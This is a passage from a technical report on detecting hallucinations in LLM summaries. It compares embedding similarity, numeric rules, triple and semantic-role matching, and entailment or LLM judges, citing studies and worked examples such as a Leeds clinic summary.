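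Searching the whole report for "The Group" would take less work, but it would not establish that this cash belongs to the group and not to a subsidiary. Coreference resolution addresses this by linking each mention to a specific thing in the text, but it also makes the linking errors that Lin and Zeldes measured.

Knowledge-base linking can match names that share little or no spelling. The program looks up each name in a database of entities and compares the entries. This works well for public bodies and famous people, but a doctor at a clinic in Leeds may have no entry. Ambiguous names are a greater danger, because a linker that picks the best-known entry for both texts will match two different things that share a name. Kriman suggests choosing among the entities present in the source, which limits this risk. Abbreviations often need no outside database, because careful writers spell them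 out at first use, as in "European Central Bank (ECB)", and the program can collect these definitions before matching.

### Embeddings, opposites and negation

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training moves the vectors of related texts closer together. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

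cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and |a| is the length of vector a. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The check treats two wordings as the same concept if the result is above a chosen threshold, so it can match "optometrist" with "eye specialist" even though they share no words.

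False details can score just as high. With BERTScore, Fischer and colleagues found a similarity of 97% between jail terms of 4 and 7 years. BERTScore compares token embeddings and pairs each token with its closest counterpart. A threshold strict enough to reject this pair would also reject many good paraphrases.

This happens because the models learn meaning largely from context, and opposites occur in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Almost any sentence that can contain one adjective can contain the other, so their vectors end up close together. Likewise, both 4 and 7 fit into "jailed for … years".

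Raising the similarity threshold does not reliably exclude opposites and loosely related terms. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) built a database of Turkish synonyms and warn that such terms often still pass a cut-off of 0.85 or higher. They trained a separate classifier to distinguish synonyms, opposites and sister terms such as "cat" and "dog". It reached a macro F1 of 90%, but an LLM had supplied 98% of the labelled pairs, so the score partly measures agreement with that LLM. They also found that chains of plausible matches drift in meaning, in one case from "hot" through "spicy" and "pain" to "depression". A concept check should therefore compare each summary concept directly with the source rather than through a chain of near-synonyms.

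*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that the internal activations of language models contain information that distinguishes synonyms from opposites, but that cosine similarity does not reveal it. Detecting the difference requires a classifier trained to tell the two apart, as in the Turkish project.

Negation causes similar trouble. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models scored the negation as more similar to the headline, and the ninth scored the two equally. This example is worse than average. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated only roughly similar, it scored higher about half the time.

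*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) uses a harder test. Each item has an original passage, a faithful rewrite in another style, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as a magnesium surface that becomes a beryllium one. On 8,327 test items, a small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time. Further training on such examples raised its share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37%. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, so the test strongly favours the near-copies. A concept check compares much shorter phrases, in which a changed word counts for more, but it can still fail, as it did with the jail terms.

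### Numbers, units and dates

Embeddings are particularly unsuitable for comparing quantities. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, probably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike. The models averaged 68% accuracy in deciding which of two measurements was nearer to a third, against 50% for guessing. They were also unreliable on conversions such as 1 metre to 100 centimetres. Training a simple model to reweight the vectors helped only slightly, so the cosine formula is not the main cause of the errors.

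Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found the same weakness in full sentences. They asked, for example, who owns over 15% of a company, and offered two answers that differed only in the size of the stake, 20% or 5%. On average, thirteen models put the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time. The models also treated the equal values 8% and 0.08 differently.

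Ordinary code can handle these cases by converting each quantity to a number with a standard unit. Deciding how much difference to allow is harder. *CHI* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) accepts a quantity if it passes any one of four rules. For each rule, the last column gives a pair that the rule could wrongly accept.

| Rule | A pair it rightly accepts | A pair it could wrongly accept |
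|---|---|---|
| Same value after normalisation | "2,500" and "2.5K" | 2,500 patients and 2,500 staff |
| Within 5% | "approximately 2.5 million" and 2,487,000 | 430 patients and 412 patients |
| Follows by arithmetic from numbers in the source | $2.5 billion for the half-year, from quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion | An invented figure that happens to equal the sum of two unrelated ones |
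| Same date on the calendar | "last Tuesday" and the date it refers to | 3 April and March 4, if both texts write 3/4 |

The method also records what each number describes, but uses this only to choose when several numbers match. If it required the descriptions to agree for every match, it would not match a number describing patients with one describing staff.

A flat 5% tolerance is too loose for exact counts and unusable for calendar years, since 5% of 2026 is about a century. A better rule is to round the source's number to the precision used in the summary and require the two to match. By that rule, 2,487,000 supports "2.5 million", but 412 does not support "430". When the program checks sums, it should add only figures of the same kind, such as revenues for consecutive quarters, because a report with 50 numbers has 1,225 possible sums of two and a wrong figure could match one by chance.

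### General and specific terms

Whether "London" and "England" should count as a match depends on which word is in the source and which is in the summary. If the source describes a clinic in London, a summary that places it in England is vaguer but faithful. If the source mentions only England, "London" is an unsupported detail. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a threshold must accept both cases or reject both.

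If a knowledge base records that London is in England, the check can use it to tell which term is broader. The check then accepts a summary term that is broader than the source's and flags one that is narrower. Fischer and colleagues found that word matching fails similarly on "save 5$" and "save money", and on the company Accord Healthcare and "pharmaceutical firm". Matching the last pair requires knowing what the company does.

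Negation reverses a directional rule, so "no clinics closed in London" does not support "no clinics closed in England". A check that extracts only the place names cannot detect the negation.

Making an embedding model stricter about facts can worsen the problem. After Adeola's training, a classifier that used the model's vectors to identify entailment, contradiction or neither fell from 71% accuracy to 53%. The training had rewarded texts for containing the same facts, so it penalised faithful texts that left some out, as summaries normally do.

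### Soft source precision

Instead of a yes-or-no decision, the check can give partial credit. In the soft version of source precision that Fischer and colleagues use for named entities, each summary concept takes the similarity of its best match in the source, and the score is the average:

soft source precision = (1 ÷ |C(summary)|) × Σ max sim(c, d)

The sum runs over the summary's concepts *c*, and the maximum is over the source concepts *d* of the same type, such as people or dates. If sim is 1 for identical concepts and 0 for all others, this is ordinary source precision.

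For example, a summary might contain "Leeds", "Myles Anderson" and the jail term "7 years", while the source contains "Leeds", "Anderson" and "4 years". Exact matching accepts only "Leeds", for a score of 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Token F1, which combines the shares of each phrase's words that also appear in the other, gives 1, 0.67 and 0.5, for an average of 0.72. If an embedding model gives 1, 0.90 and 0.97, the average is 0.96, and the false jail term scores higher than the fuller name. Partial credit helps with names, but here it almost completely hides the false jail term.

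Restricting matches to the same type prevents some errors, such as matching a person with a place. In this implementation, however, the calculation excludes a summary entity if the source has no entity of its type. An invented date in a summary of a document that contains no dates would therefore not count against the summary.

Fischer and colleagues tested four similarity functions for the entity check in two ways. They measured how well the scores correlated with human judgements of 2,000 summaries of BBC articles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also took 373 pairs of summary sentences, one faithful and one not, and counted how often the faithful sentence scored higher.

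| Similarity function | Correlation with human judgements (Pearson) | Faithful sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.251 | 18.5% |
| Token F1 | 0.252 | 18.5% |
| BERTScore | 0.151 | 26.5% |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.200 | 29.5% |

The simple string methods agreed better with human judgments, while the embedding methods did better on the sentence pairs. The embeddings' advantage may come mostly from the test counting ties as wrong. Nearly all the entities in both sentences of a pair also occurred in the source, so exact matching often gave both sentences a perfect score. Embeddings produce finer differences in score, meaningful or not, and so fewer ties. All four functions did worse on the pairs than the 50% expected from guessing. These results give little reason to prefer embeddings to plain string matching for named entities.

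### Using an LLM for the doubtful cases

An LLM is the most flexible matcher because it can use the surrounding passage. It can recognise that "thirty six whales" supports "a number of whales", or work out who "the Group" is. Like an LLM extractor, it can also fill in facts from its training, such as Mr Juncker's first name. The prompt should ask whether the source supports every part of the summary's wording, because asking only whether two names refer to the same person makes this mistake more likely. Lin and Zeldes found that GPT-4o overlooked matches when given all of a document's entities at once, so they supplied 15 to 20 at a time.

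The system by Acharya and colleagues uses an LLM only when embedding similarity is inconclusive. It links a concept automatically if the best candidate in the database has a similarity of at least 0.80. If the similarity is between 0.55 and 0.80, an LLM receives the passage and a list of candidates and must return one of them or "no match". The team chose these thresholds by having the LLM assess a sample of pairs at each level of similarity. The LLM confirmed 93% of pairs between 0.80 and 0.85, but only 72% of those just below 0.80 and 58% of those just above 0.55.

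The middle band held 2,639 of the sampled pairs, of which the LLM accepted 1,605 as matches and rejected 1,034. A concept check with a single cutoff at 0.80 would lose all 1,605 matches and could raise a false alarm for each, while a cutoff at 0.55 would accept all 1,034 mismatches. These counts assume the LLM's decisions are correct, so they are a better guide to how many pairs are in dispute than to how many errors a cutoff would make.

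### How the threshold changes the reported rate

The same team also measured how the threshold affects a published hallucination rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to supply a supporting passage from the paper for every fact it extracted. A program searched for that passage in a text version of the PDF, scored the match from 0 to 100 using fuzzy string matching, and counted the passage as hallucinated if the score fell below the threshold.

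| Threshold | Unmatched, all passages | Unmatched, without passages from tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% increased the overall rate by about a quarter. Excluding tables and figures had a much larger effect, cutting the rate to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to the two PDF-reading programs, which rendered tables and figures in different words. Most of the apparent hallucinations were therefore probably mismatches between two readings of the same page. In the remaining text, the threshold had a larger relative effect, and the rate at 80% was more than double the rate at 70%.

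Each embedding model also needs its own threshold. Cao compared the similarity scores that different models gave to sentence pairs people considered unrelated. Most models' scores fell between 0.2 and 0.8, but those from the E5 family fell between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 could therefore exclude nearly all unrelated pairs with one model but admit many with another. The practical way to choose a threshold is to label a few hundred pairs from the kind of document the check will handle, then count the wrong and missed matches at several thresholds.

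## What changes when relations are compared instead of single concepts?

A check that compares single concepts cannot tell who did what. Suppose that an LLM summarizes the sentence about the Leeds clinic like this:

> "Osei told Leeds City Council on March 3 that the council will end its Saturday services."

Osei, the council, the date and the Saturday services all have counterparts in the source, so source precision is 4 ÷ 4, or 1.0. But in the source, the clinic will end the services, and the council only hears about it. Comparing triples (subject, relation, object) reveals this intrinsic hallucination, even though all the concepts in it come from the source.

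| Triple in the source | Triple in the summary | Match |
|---|---|---|
| (Osei, told, Leeds council) | (Osei, told, Leeds City Council) | Yes |
| (clinic, treated, 412 patients) | None | Not needed, because a summary may leave things out |
| (clinic, will end, Saturday service) | (council, will end, Saturday services) | No, the subjects differ |

Only one of the summary's two triples has a match, so the summary's score falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the flag marks the false claim. *HalluGraph* stores such triples as a graph, with each relation as an arrow from subject to object, so swapping the subject and object reverses the arrow.

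Huang, Feng and colleagues give an even shorter example in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021). The source reads "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football", but in the summary Jenny likes football. They attribute such errors to models that misunderstand the facts in the source and combine parts of different ones. Triples also cover verbs, which noun-phrase extractors leave out. In an example from *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the source reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an Ebola vaccine, but the summary says the FDA rejected it. Both texts name the same agency and vaccine, so only comparing the relations reveals the error.

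Comparing relations makes matching harder, because a triple matches only if its subject, relation and object all match. If a program correctly matches 95% of faithful subjects, relations and objects, and its errors are independent, it will match only 86% of faithful triples and wrongly flag the other 14% as hallucinated.

### Why free-form relations rarely match

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, were among the first to score summaries by their triples. Their models generated the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, and the team compared each one with the real opening section:

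factual accuracy = matching triples ÷ comparable triples in the generated text

A triple from the generated text is comparable if the real section has a triple with the same subject and relation. For example, if the real text is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the generated text is "Brad Pitt was born in 1961", the two triples are comparable but do not match, so accuracy is 0. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, is 0.83 for the same pair because five of the six words match.

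The team also took real opening sections and swapped dates, places and people within each one. In one example, Barack Obama's birthday and wedding day are swapped, as are Honolulu and Chicago. Every name and date in the altered text still occurs in the original, so a check on single concepts would find nothing wrong. ROUGE-1 still scored the altered texts at 97%. Two extraction models that the team had trained gave them 59% and 65%. It is unclear how far the scores should have fallen, because the paper lists an "expected accuracy" of 31% but defines it as the share of facts that the team had corrupted.

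An older tool called OpenIE, short for open information extraction, scored the altered texts at 87%. OpenIE takes the relation from whatever words link the subject and object. "Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes (Obama, born in, Hawaii), while "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" becomes (Hawaii, is the birthplace of, Obama). The sentences state the same fact, but no part of one triple matches the corresponding part of the other. OpenIE also produces many redundant or meaningless triples. From a short biography of the actor and film producer Christopher Simon, it extracted more than thirty triples, including many near-duplicates about his producing credits and the meaningless (Rent, To Room is, Delivery), which mixes words from the film titles *Room To Rent* and *The Delivery*.

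Goodrich and colleagues' own models choose each relation from a fixed list taken from the Wikidata database, so both sentences about Obama produce the same triple, with a relation such as "place of birth". The table shows how well the scores agreed with human ratings of factual accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Texts about actors | Texts on all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenIE | 0.258 | 0.128 |
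| Overlap in pairs of words (ROUGE-2) | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| Best model with fixed relations | 0.668 | 0.453 |

Fixed relations clearly perform better than open ones but hardly better than word overlap, and each column is based on only 30 texts. OpenIE has not done better in later work. Li and colleagues report correlations between 0.00 and 0.16 for it on two news-summary benchmarks, and Fischer and colleagues also obtained weak results.

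The program cannot extract a fact whose relation is not on its fixed list. Wikidata covers birthplaces, professions and citizenship well, but it probably has no relation for a clinic ending its Saturday service. Even for relations on the list, the best model found only 61% of the facts in its test data. Goodrich and colleagues also point out that their models may make errors when "not" is added to a sentence, or when the sentence uses "wife" or "husband" where the database has "spouse".

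The rule about comparable triples is a bigger problem. In the Leeds summary, the false triple has the subject "council" and the relation "will end". No triple in the source has both, so the formula ignores the false triple and gives the summary a perfect score. It would miss an invented state grant for the same reason. The rule makes some sense in the original experiment because a real opening section is only another summary, and a fact missing from it may still be true. But it doesn't make sense for a comparison with the full source document, because the check should find claims that the source doesn't support.

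### Seven roles instead of three

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) compares the summary with its source and drops that rule. Its method, SRLScore, also replaces the list of relations with grammar. Semantic role labelling finds each verb in a sentence and works out who did the action, to what, for whom, when and where. SRLScore stores the result as a tuple, an ordered list with seven places:

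(agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time, location)

The relation is the verb, and the patient is the person or thing that the action affects. The sentence "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" becomes the tuple (Mueller, none, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin). The tuple should stay the same if the sentence is reworded to begin with Mary or the book, because the roles do not depend on word order. A sentence with several verbs produces several tuples.

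To score a summary, the program takes each of its tuples *s* and compares it with every source tuple *r*, role by role:

support(s, r) = Σ wᵢ × sim(sᵢ, rᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of role *i*, normally 1/7, and sim is the similarity of the two entries, from 0 to 1. Both sums cover only the roles that the summary tuple fills. The program keeps the highest support that each summary tuple receives from any source tuple, then averages these values:

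SRLScore = (1 ÷ number of summary tuples) × Σ max support(s, r)

This is the same calculation as soft source precision, with tuples in place of concepts.

Dividing by the total weight of the filled roles keeps short sentences from scoring low just because they leave roles empty. "The clinic will end its Saturday services" fills three of the seven roles: agent, relation and patient. If all three match, the weighted sum is 3/7, or 0.43, a low score for a faithful sentence. Dividing by 3/7 raises it to 1. For "the council will end its Saturday services", only the relation and the patient match, so the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, which is still high for a claim that names the wrong organisation. If the summary also contained three fully supported tuples, its overall score would be 0.92.

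SRLScore's developers tested the full method and three simpler versions on three sets of summaries that people had rated. Two of the sets, from a collection called QAGS, contain 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 of XSum articles. The third, SummEval, contains 16 models' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives each version's correlation with the human ratings.

| Version | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
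|---|---|---|---|
| Seven roles with re-weighting | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Seven roles without re-weighting | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Agent, relation and patient only | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| The same three roles, with Goodrich and colleagues' rule | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Restoring the rule about comparable triples hurt results most on the two sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries. The four extra roles helped on all three sets, though the gain was statistically significant mainly on SummEval. Re-weighting appears to help about as much, but none of its gains were significant. The results in the top row are also slightly inflated, because the team picked the similarity function that worked best on each set.

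These were competitive results for 2023. BARTScore uses the model BART to calculate how probable the summary is given the source, and its strongest version reached 0.73, 0.19 and 0.35 on the first set. None of the differences between the specialised methods were significant. All of them did poorly on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries reword the article heavily. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in the human ratings.

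SRLScore took 2.35 seconds per summary, about ten times as long as BARTScore (0.22 to 0.23 seconds). Adding coreference resolution raised the time to 19.32 seconds, because the program then copies each tuple for every name or pronoun that refers to the same entity and compares all the copies. Coreference resolution improved the correlation on XSum to 0.27 but lowered it slightly, to 0.65, on the CNN/DailyMail set from QAGS. The extra time is probably worthwhile only for summaries that heavily reword their source.

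Keeping each tuple intact also matters. Fischer and colleagues pooled the roles of a whole document, with all the agents in one list and all the patients in another. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* notes that their version agreed less well with human ratings. With pooling, the claim that Jenny likes playing football would pass, because Jenny is among the agents and football is among the things people like.

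### Two scores that went wrong

The developers of SRLScore also looked for summaries that it scored very differently from human raters. Two examples from XSum show opposite errors.

| Source | Summary | Human rating | SRLScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former England fast bowler Chris Tremlett has announced his retirement | Former England seamer James Tremlett has announced his retirement | 0 | 0.87 |
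| The head of the advertising group Dentsu is to step down following an employee's suicide | The chief executive of the advertising firm Dentsu will resign after a worker killed herself | 1 | 0.10 |

Counting shared words, one of the three similarity functions the team tried, reproduces both scores. In the cricketer's case, the verb and the patient ("his retirement") match perfectly, so each scores 1. Three of the five words in the summary's agent ("former", "England" and "Tremlett") also occur in the source's agent, for a similarity of 0.6. The average of 0.6, 1 and 1 is 0.87.

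The Dentsu summary has two tuples. In the tuple for "resign", five of the agent's eight words match (the original has "Japanese advertising firm Dentsu"), which gives 0.625. "Resign" shares no words with "step", the verb that the program extracted from "step down", and the two descriptions of the suicide share no words either. Both parts score 0, so the tuple averages 0.21. The tuple for the worker who killed herself matches nothing and scores 0, which brings the summary's average to 0.10.

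An exact name check would easily flag the wrong first name in "James Tremlett". Comparing relations therefore works best alongside an exact check on names and numbers.

SRLScore's developers say human raters use "strike-out scoring", in which a single mistake ruins the rating, while SRLScore gives credit for everything that is right. Using the lowest tuple score instead of the average would not have helped with the Tremlett summary, which has only one tuple. The program would have to use the lowest role score, 0.6, and reject anything below a strict threshold. But that would make the Dentsu summary fail even more clearly, because its verb scores 0. Stricter scoring needs better matching first, especially for verbs.

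### Testing each triple against the source text

One way to avoid the matching problem is to extract triples only from the summary and have a model judge whether the source text supports each one. The model can match "was born in Hawaii" with "has Hawaii as a birthplace", and it can use facts in the source that an extractor would have missed. An entailment model or an LLM judge can do this comparison as part of the concept check. Either can also assess a whole summary without triples, as an alternative to the concept check.

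*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives each triple to an entailment model. This produced higher balanced accuracy on several hallucination benchmarks than using the same models without triples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful texts that a detector passes and the share of hallucinated texts that it catches, so guessing gives 50%. The method also identifies which triples lack support, and the team used this to correct most of the hallucinations.

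Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, use an LLM to extract the triples and either an LLM or a smaller entailment model to check them. Each triple receives one of three verdicts:

- **Entailment:** the source supports the triple.
- **Contradiction:** the source conflicts with it, as when a summary has the Leeds clinic treating 472 patients.
- **Neutral:** the source neither supports nor refutes it, as with the invented state grant.

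Contradiction and Neutral correspond roughly to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Separating them helps an editor, who can use the source to correct a contradiction but may have to delete a neutral claim or find evidence for it elsewhere.

The team tested RefChecker on 2,100 responses by seven LLMs and had people label about 11,000 triples. A third of the test prompts supply a reliable text for tasks such as summarisation. For these prompts, people judged that 6% of the triples contradicted the text, compared with 25% when the models had to answer from memory.

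Hu and colleagues had seven checkers judge the same responses whole, as sentences, as shorter free-form claims, and as triples. Triples gave the best results, with a macro F1 about 10 points higher than whole responses. Sentences scored about 5 points higher than whole responses, but free-form claims scored 3.5 points lower than sentences, partly because such claims can overlap. In all three parts of the benchmark, the hallucination rates measured by RefChecker also correlated better with the rates found by humans than those measured by three earlier detectors. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 6.8 to 26.1 points. In the part that provided a reliable text, RefChecker's correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.40 for the best earlier detector.

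Extraction caused few of the remaining errors. In a hand check of 30 responses, 98.2% of the triples GPT-4 extracted were faithful to the response, and it extracted 92.2% of the triples it should have. Judging the triples was harder. When given a reliable text to check against, GPT-4 reached the right verdict 80% of the time, but its macro F1 over the three verdicts was only 58%. Most triples in this setting are supported, so a checker can be right most of the time while doing poorly on the unsupported ones. Claude 2 often labeled neutral triples as contradictions because it relied on outside knowledge instead of the text. These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better, but they could still use outside knowledge when judging.

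### Returning to two sets of triples

Some recent systems have returned to extracting triples from both texts. A program then needs to extract the source's triples only once, however many summaries it checks, and it can show an editor which source triple is closest to the claim. *FactSim* (2026), a method for summaries of opinions such as reviews, uses GPT-4 to extract tuples from both texts and compares them by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This makes matching flexible, but embeddings are known to handle opposites and numbers poorly.

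In *Graphing the Truth*, Agrawal (2025) tried to improve on GraphEval with GraphEval+. It extracts triples from the source and the summary, uses embeddings to find the source triples most similar to each summary triple, and gives only those to an entailment model. Entailment models perform poorly on long documents, so this was meant to avoid using the full source as input. The table shows the results on SummEval.

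| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entailment model alone | 66% |
| The same model with GraphEval | 71.5% |
| The same model with GraphEval+ | 53% |
| The same model on single sentences, after resolving pronouns | 67% |
| The same, with the sentences before and after | 70% |

GraphEval+ did little better than guessing. Agrawal suggests that one cause was a rule that counted any failed extraction as a hallucination, which would have turned technical faults into false alarms. The design also has more ways to fail, because the entailment model never receives the evidence if the extractor misses the relevant fact in the source or the similarity search does not select it. The run took about eight hours, compared with about thirty minutes for the sentence-based method. Agrawal took the figures for the entailment model alone and for GraphEval from the earlier paper, so small differences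 mean little, but a gap of 18.5 points is too large to dismiss.

A master's thesis at TU Wien, *Offene Informationsextraktion zur Faktenprüfung großer Sprachmodelle* (Osmanaj, 2025), had more success by leaving the comparison to a strong LLM. An LLM extracted triples from answers to biomedical questions and from the reference documents. GPT-4o then received both sets and judged which answer triples were supported. It could judge many triples in one request, whereas RefChecker needs one request per triple. For the test data, an LLM wrote answers and then inserted subtle errors, such as changing "approximately 25%" of a type of tumour to "exactly 30%".

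| | Comparing two sets of triples | RefChecker's prompt, with the reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated triples caught | 106 of 120 (88%) | 120 of 120 (100%) |
| Supported triples that pass | 485 of 593 (82%) | 145 of 611 (24%) |
| Flags that are correct | 106 of 214 (50%) | 120 of 586 (20%) |

The better method passed 82% of the supported triples, but half of its flags were still false alarms because supported triples were about five times as common as hallucinated ones. On two further sets of questions, 50% and 44% of the flags were correct. The method caught 85% of altered details, such as numbers, and about 90% of invented content. An ordinary numerical comparison could have caught many of the altered numbers the method missed.

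The thesis does not establish that comparing triples with triples is better than comparing them with text. The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. With brief instructions, Osmanaj's own method caught only 45% of the hallucinated triples and passed 95% of the supported ones. The results in the table came from a prompt with detailed rules and a request for short reasons, while RefChecker's prompt was not tuned this way. The labels may also have put RefChecker at a disadvantage. A triple counted as supported if the original answer contained it, but the LLM that wrote those answers was instructed to add background. Although people reviewed the triples, some of RefChecker's 466 apparent false alarms may be claims that the documents do not support. Both methods were also tested on errors planted in answers to questions, and errors that arise naturally in summaries may be easier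 or harder to find.

Checking each summary triple against the source text seems the better default because it requires one extraction instead of two, and Agrawal's results show how badly the extra steps can fail. A list of source triples is still useful for finding the right passage in a long document, as long as the model then reads the passage itself.

### What a triple leaves out

A triple contains only a subject, a relation and an object, so a false summary can match the source on all three. In the example from Li and colleagues, the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 still produces the matching triple (FDA, approved, Ebola vaccine). A check on single concepts would also miss the error, because "2014" occurs in the source. SRLScore's tuples include time, which would help here because the tuple for "approved"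 has 2019 in the source and 2014 in the summary. But the other three of the four roles match, so the score would still be 0.75.

Whether a relation is true can depend on the date, even when the summary contains no dates. Hu and colleagues give the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. If a source from 2022 mentions Trump's presidency in the past tense and the summary uses the present tense, both may produce the same triple, and the comparison would then miss the error.

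Neither a triple nor SRLScore's set of seven roles has a slot for conditions. If the Leeds source had read "will end its Saturday service unless the council provides funds", an extractor could easily produce (clinic, will end, Saturday service), and a summary that reported the end of the service as settled would match. Abolhasani and colleagues counted dropped conditions as distortions in their audit, and found more distorted or overly general elements than invented ones.

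SRLScore includes a role for negation, but its formula lowers the score only when the summary adds a negation, not when it drops one. Suppose the source states that the clinic will end its Saturday service and the summary adds "not". The summary tuple then fills four roles, three of which match, so the false sentence scores 0.75. If the source contains "not" and the summary drops it, the summary tuple has no entry for negation. The re-weighting therefore removes that role from the calculation, the three remaining roles match perfectly, and a sentence that states the opposite of the source scores 1.0. A program could avoid this by always comparing the negation entries, even when one or both are empty.

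Triples can also present a question or an opinion as a fact. One of Osmanaj's reference documents reports that researchers investigated whether certain hormone receptors control a protein called ChREBP. An extractor that returned only (receptors, control, ChREBP) would present the research question as a finding. Osmanaj's extractor returns "researchers" as the subject, "investigated whether" as the relation and the rest of the sentence as the object. This keeps the meaning, but the object is a whole clause, which another text is unlikely to word in the same way. The more context a triple keeps, the more it resembles an ordinary sentence, and the harder it is to match with another text without a model that can compare their meanings.

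Comparing triples also loses the links between facts. In the Ebola source, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and then show successful trials. Li and colleagues imagine a summary that puts the trials before the sequencing. Each step matches a triple from the source, but the order is wrong. Causal links can be lost too, since "the clinic closed because demand fell" and "demand fell because the clinic closed" can produce the same two triples if the extractor separates the clauses.

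Some faithful claims, on the other hand, don't match any single source triple. SRLScore extracts its tuples one sentence at a time and matches each summary tuple to one source tuple, so it tends to give a low score to a claim that combines two sentences. An LLM that sees all the source's triples together can combine them, as Osmanaj instructs it to. In one of the thesis's examples, a thyroid hormone called T3 activates a receptor, the receptor regulates ChREBP, and ChREBP induces the metabolism of fatty acids. Osmanaj accepts the conclusion that T3 signalling induces this metabolism. But "regulates" can mean that the receptor either increases or reduces ChREBP, and if it reduces it, the conclusion is wrong. The source text states that the receptor increases ChREBP, so a judge reading the passage could confirm the claim, but one reading only those three triples would have to guess.

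## When a concept has no counterpart in the source, is it a fabrication?

A concept with no counterpart in the source is often not a fabrication. It can be something the source states in other words, a conclusion that follows from the source, a point the source implies, or a true fact from outside the source. The check flags all of these in the same way as fabrications.

| Cause of the flag | Source | Summary | Is the summary faithful? |
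|---|---|---|---|
| Variant wording | New York | The Big Apple | Yes |
| Inference | New York | The USA | Yes |
| Implicit content | Invited to a party, Sophie answers "I am too tired" | Sophie would prefer not to go | Yes, on the usual reading |
| Background knowledge | Mr Juncker | Jean-Claude Juncker | No, but the addition is true |
| Fabrication | The clinic will end its Saturday service | The clinic lost a state grant | No |

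The New York examples come from *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* by Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), and the party invitation comes from *Entailed Between the Lines* by Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025). A flag on variant wording, an inference or implicit content is a false alarm, because the source supports the content. A flag on background knowledge is correct in that the source lacks the content, but it doesn't mean that the summary is wrong.

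### Variant wording

Akani and colleagues examined 50 BART-generated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to find out how often an unmatched name is a hallucination. A named-entity recogniser marked the names, dates and quantities in the summaries. The team took 145 of these entities that appeared in exactly the same form in the source article and 145 that did not, and three annotators classified each one.

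The counts here are calculated from the paper's percentages. The article contained 79.7% of the 290 entities in some form, or 231. Of these, 145 matched exactly and 86 were variants, such as misspelt names and dates in another format. The other 59 entities had no counterpart in the article. The annotators could infer 17 of them (28.8%) from the article and classed the remaining 42 as hallucinations.

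| What the check flags | Flags | Hallucinations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entity without an exact match | 145 | 42 | 29% |
| The same entities, minus the variants | 59 | 42 | 71% |

With exact matching, about seven flags in ten were false alarms, and variants caused 86 of the 103 false alarms. With the variants resolved, 71% of the remaining flags were correct. That is the best normalisation could achieve on this sample, because people resolved the variants. A program that recognised 80% of the variants and made no wrong matches would still flag 17 of them, along with the 17 inferences and 42 hallucinations, so 55% of its flags would be correct.

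The sample is small, so a share based on 59 entities has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The annotators also classed an entity as a hallucination if they would have needed outside sources to confirm it, so some of the 42 may be true. But a few of the false alarms happened to flag real faults. The annotators judged that the summaries used about 10% of the variants and 12% of the inferable entities in the wrong context, or about 11 entities in total. If these count as correct flags, the figure for exact matching rises from 29% to about 36%.

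Checking verbs and ordinary nouns will probably raise more false alarms than checking names, because they have more synonyms. For example, a summary may say "resign" where the source says "step down".

### True background knowledge

Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset. If the article did not support an entity, they searched the web to check whether it was true.

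| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Extrinsic hallucination, true | 441 | 15.5% |
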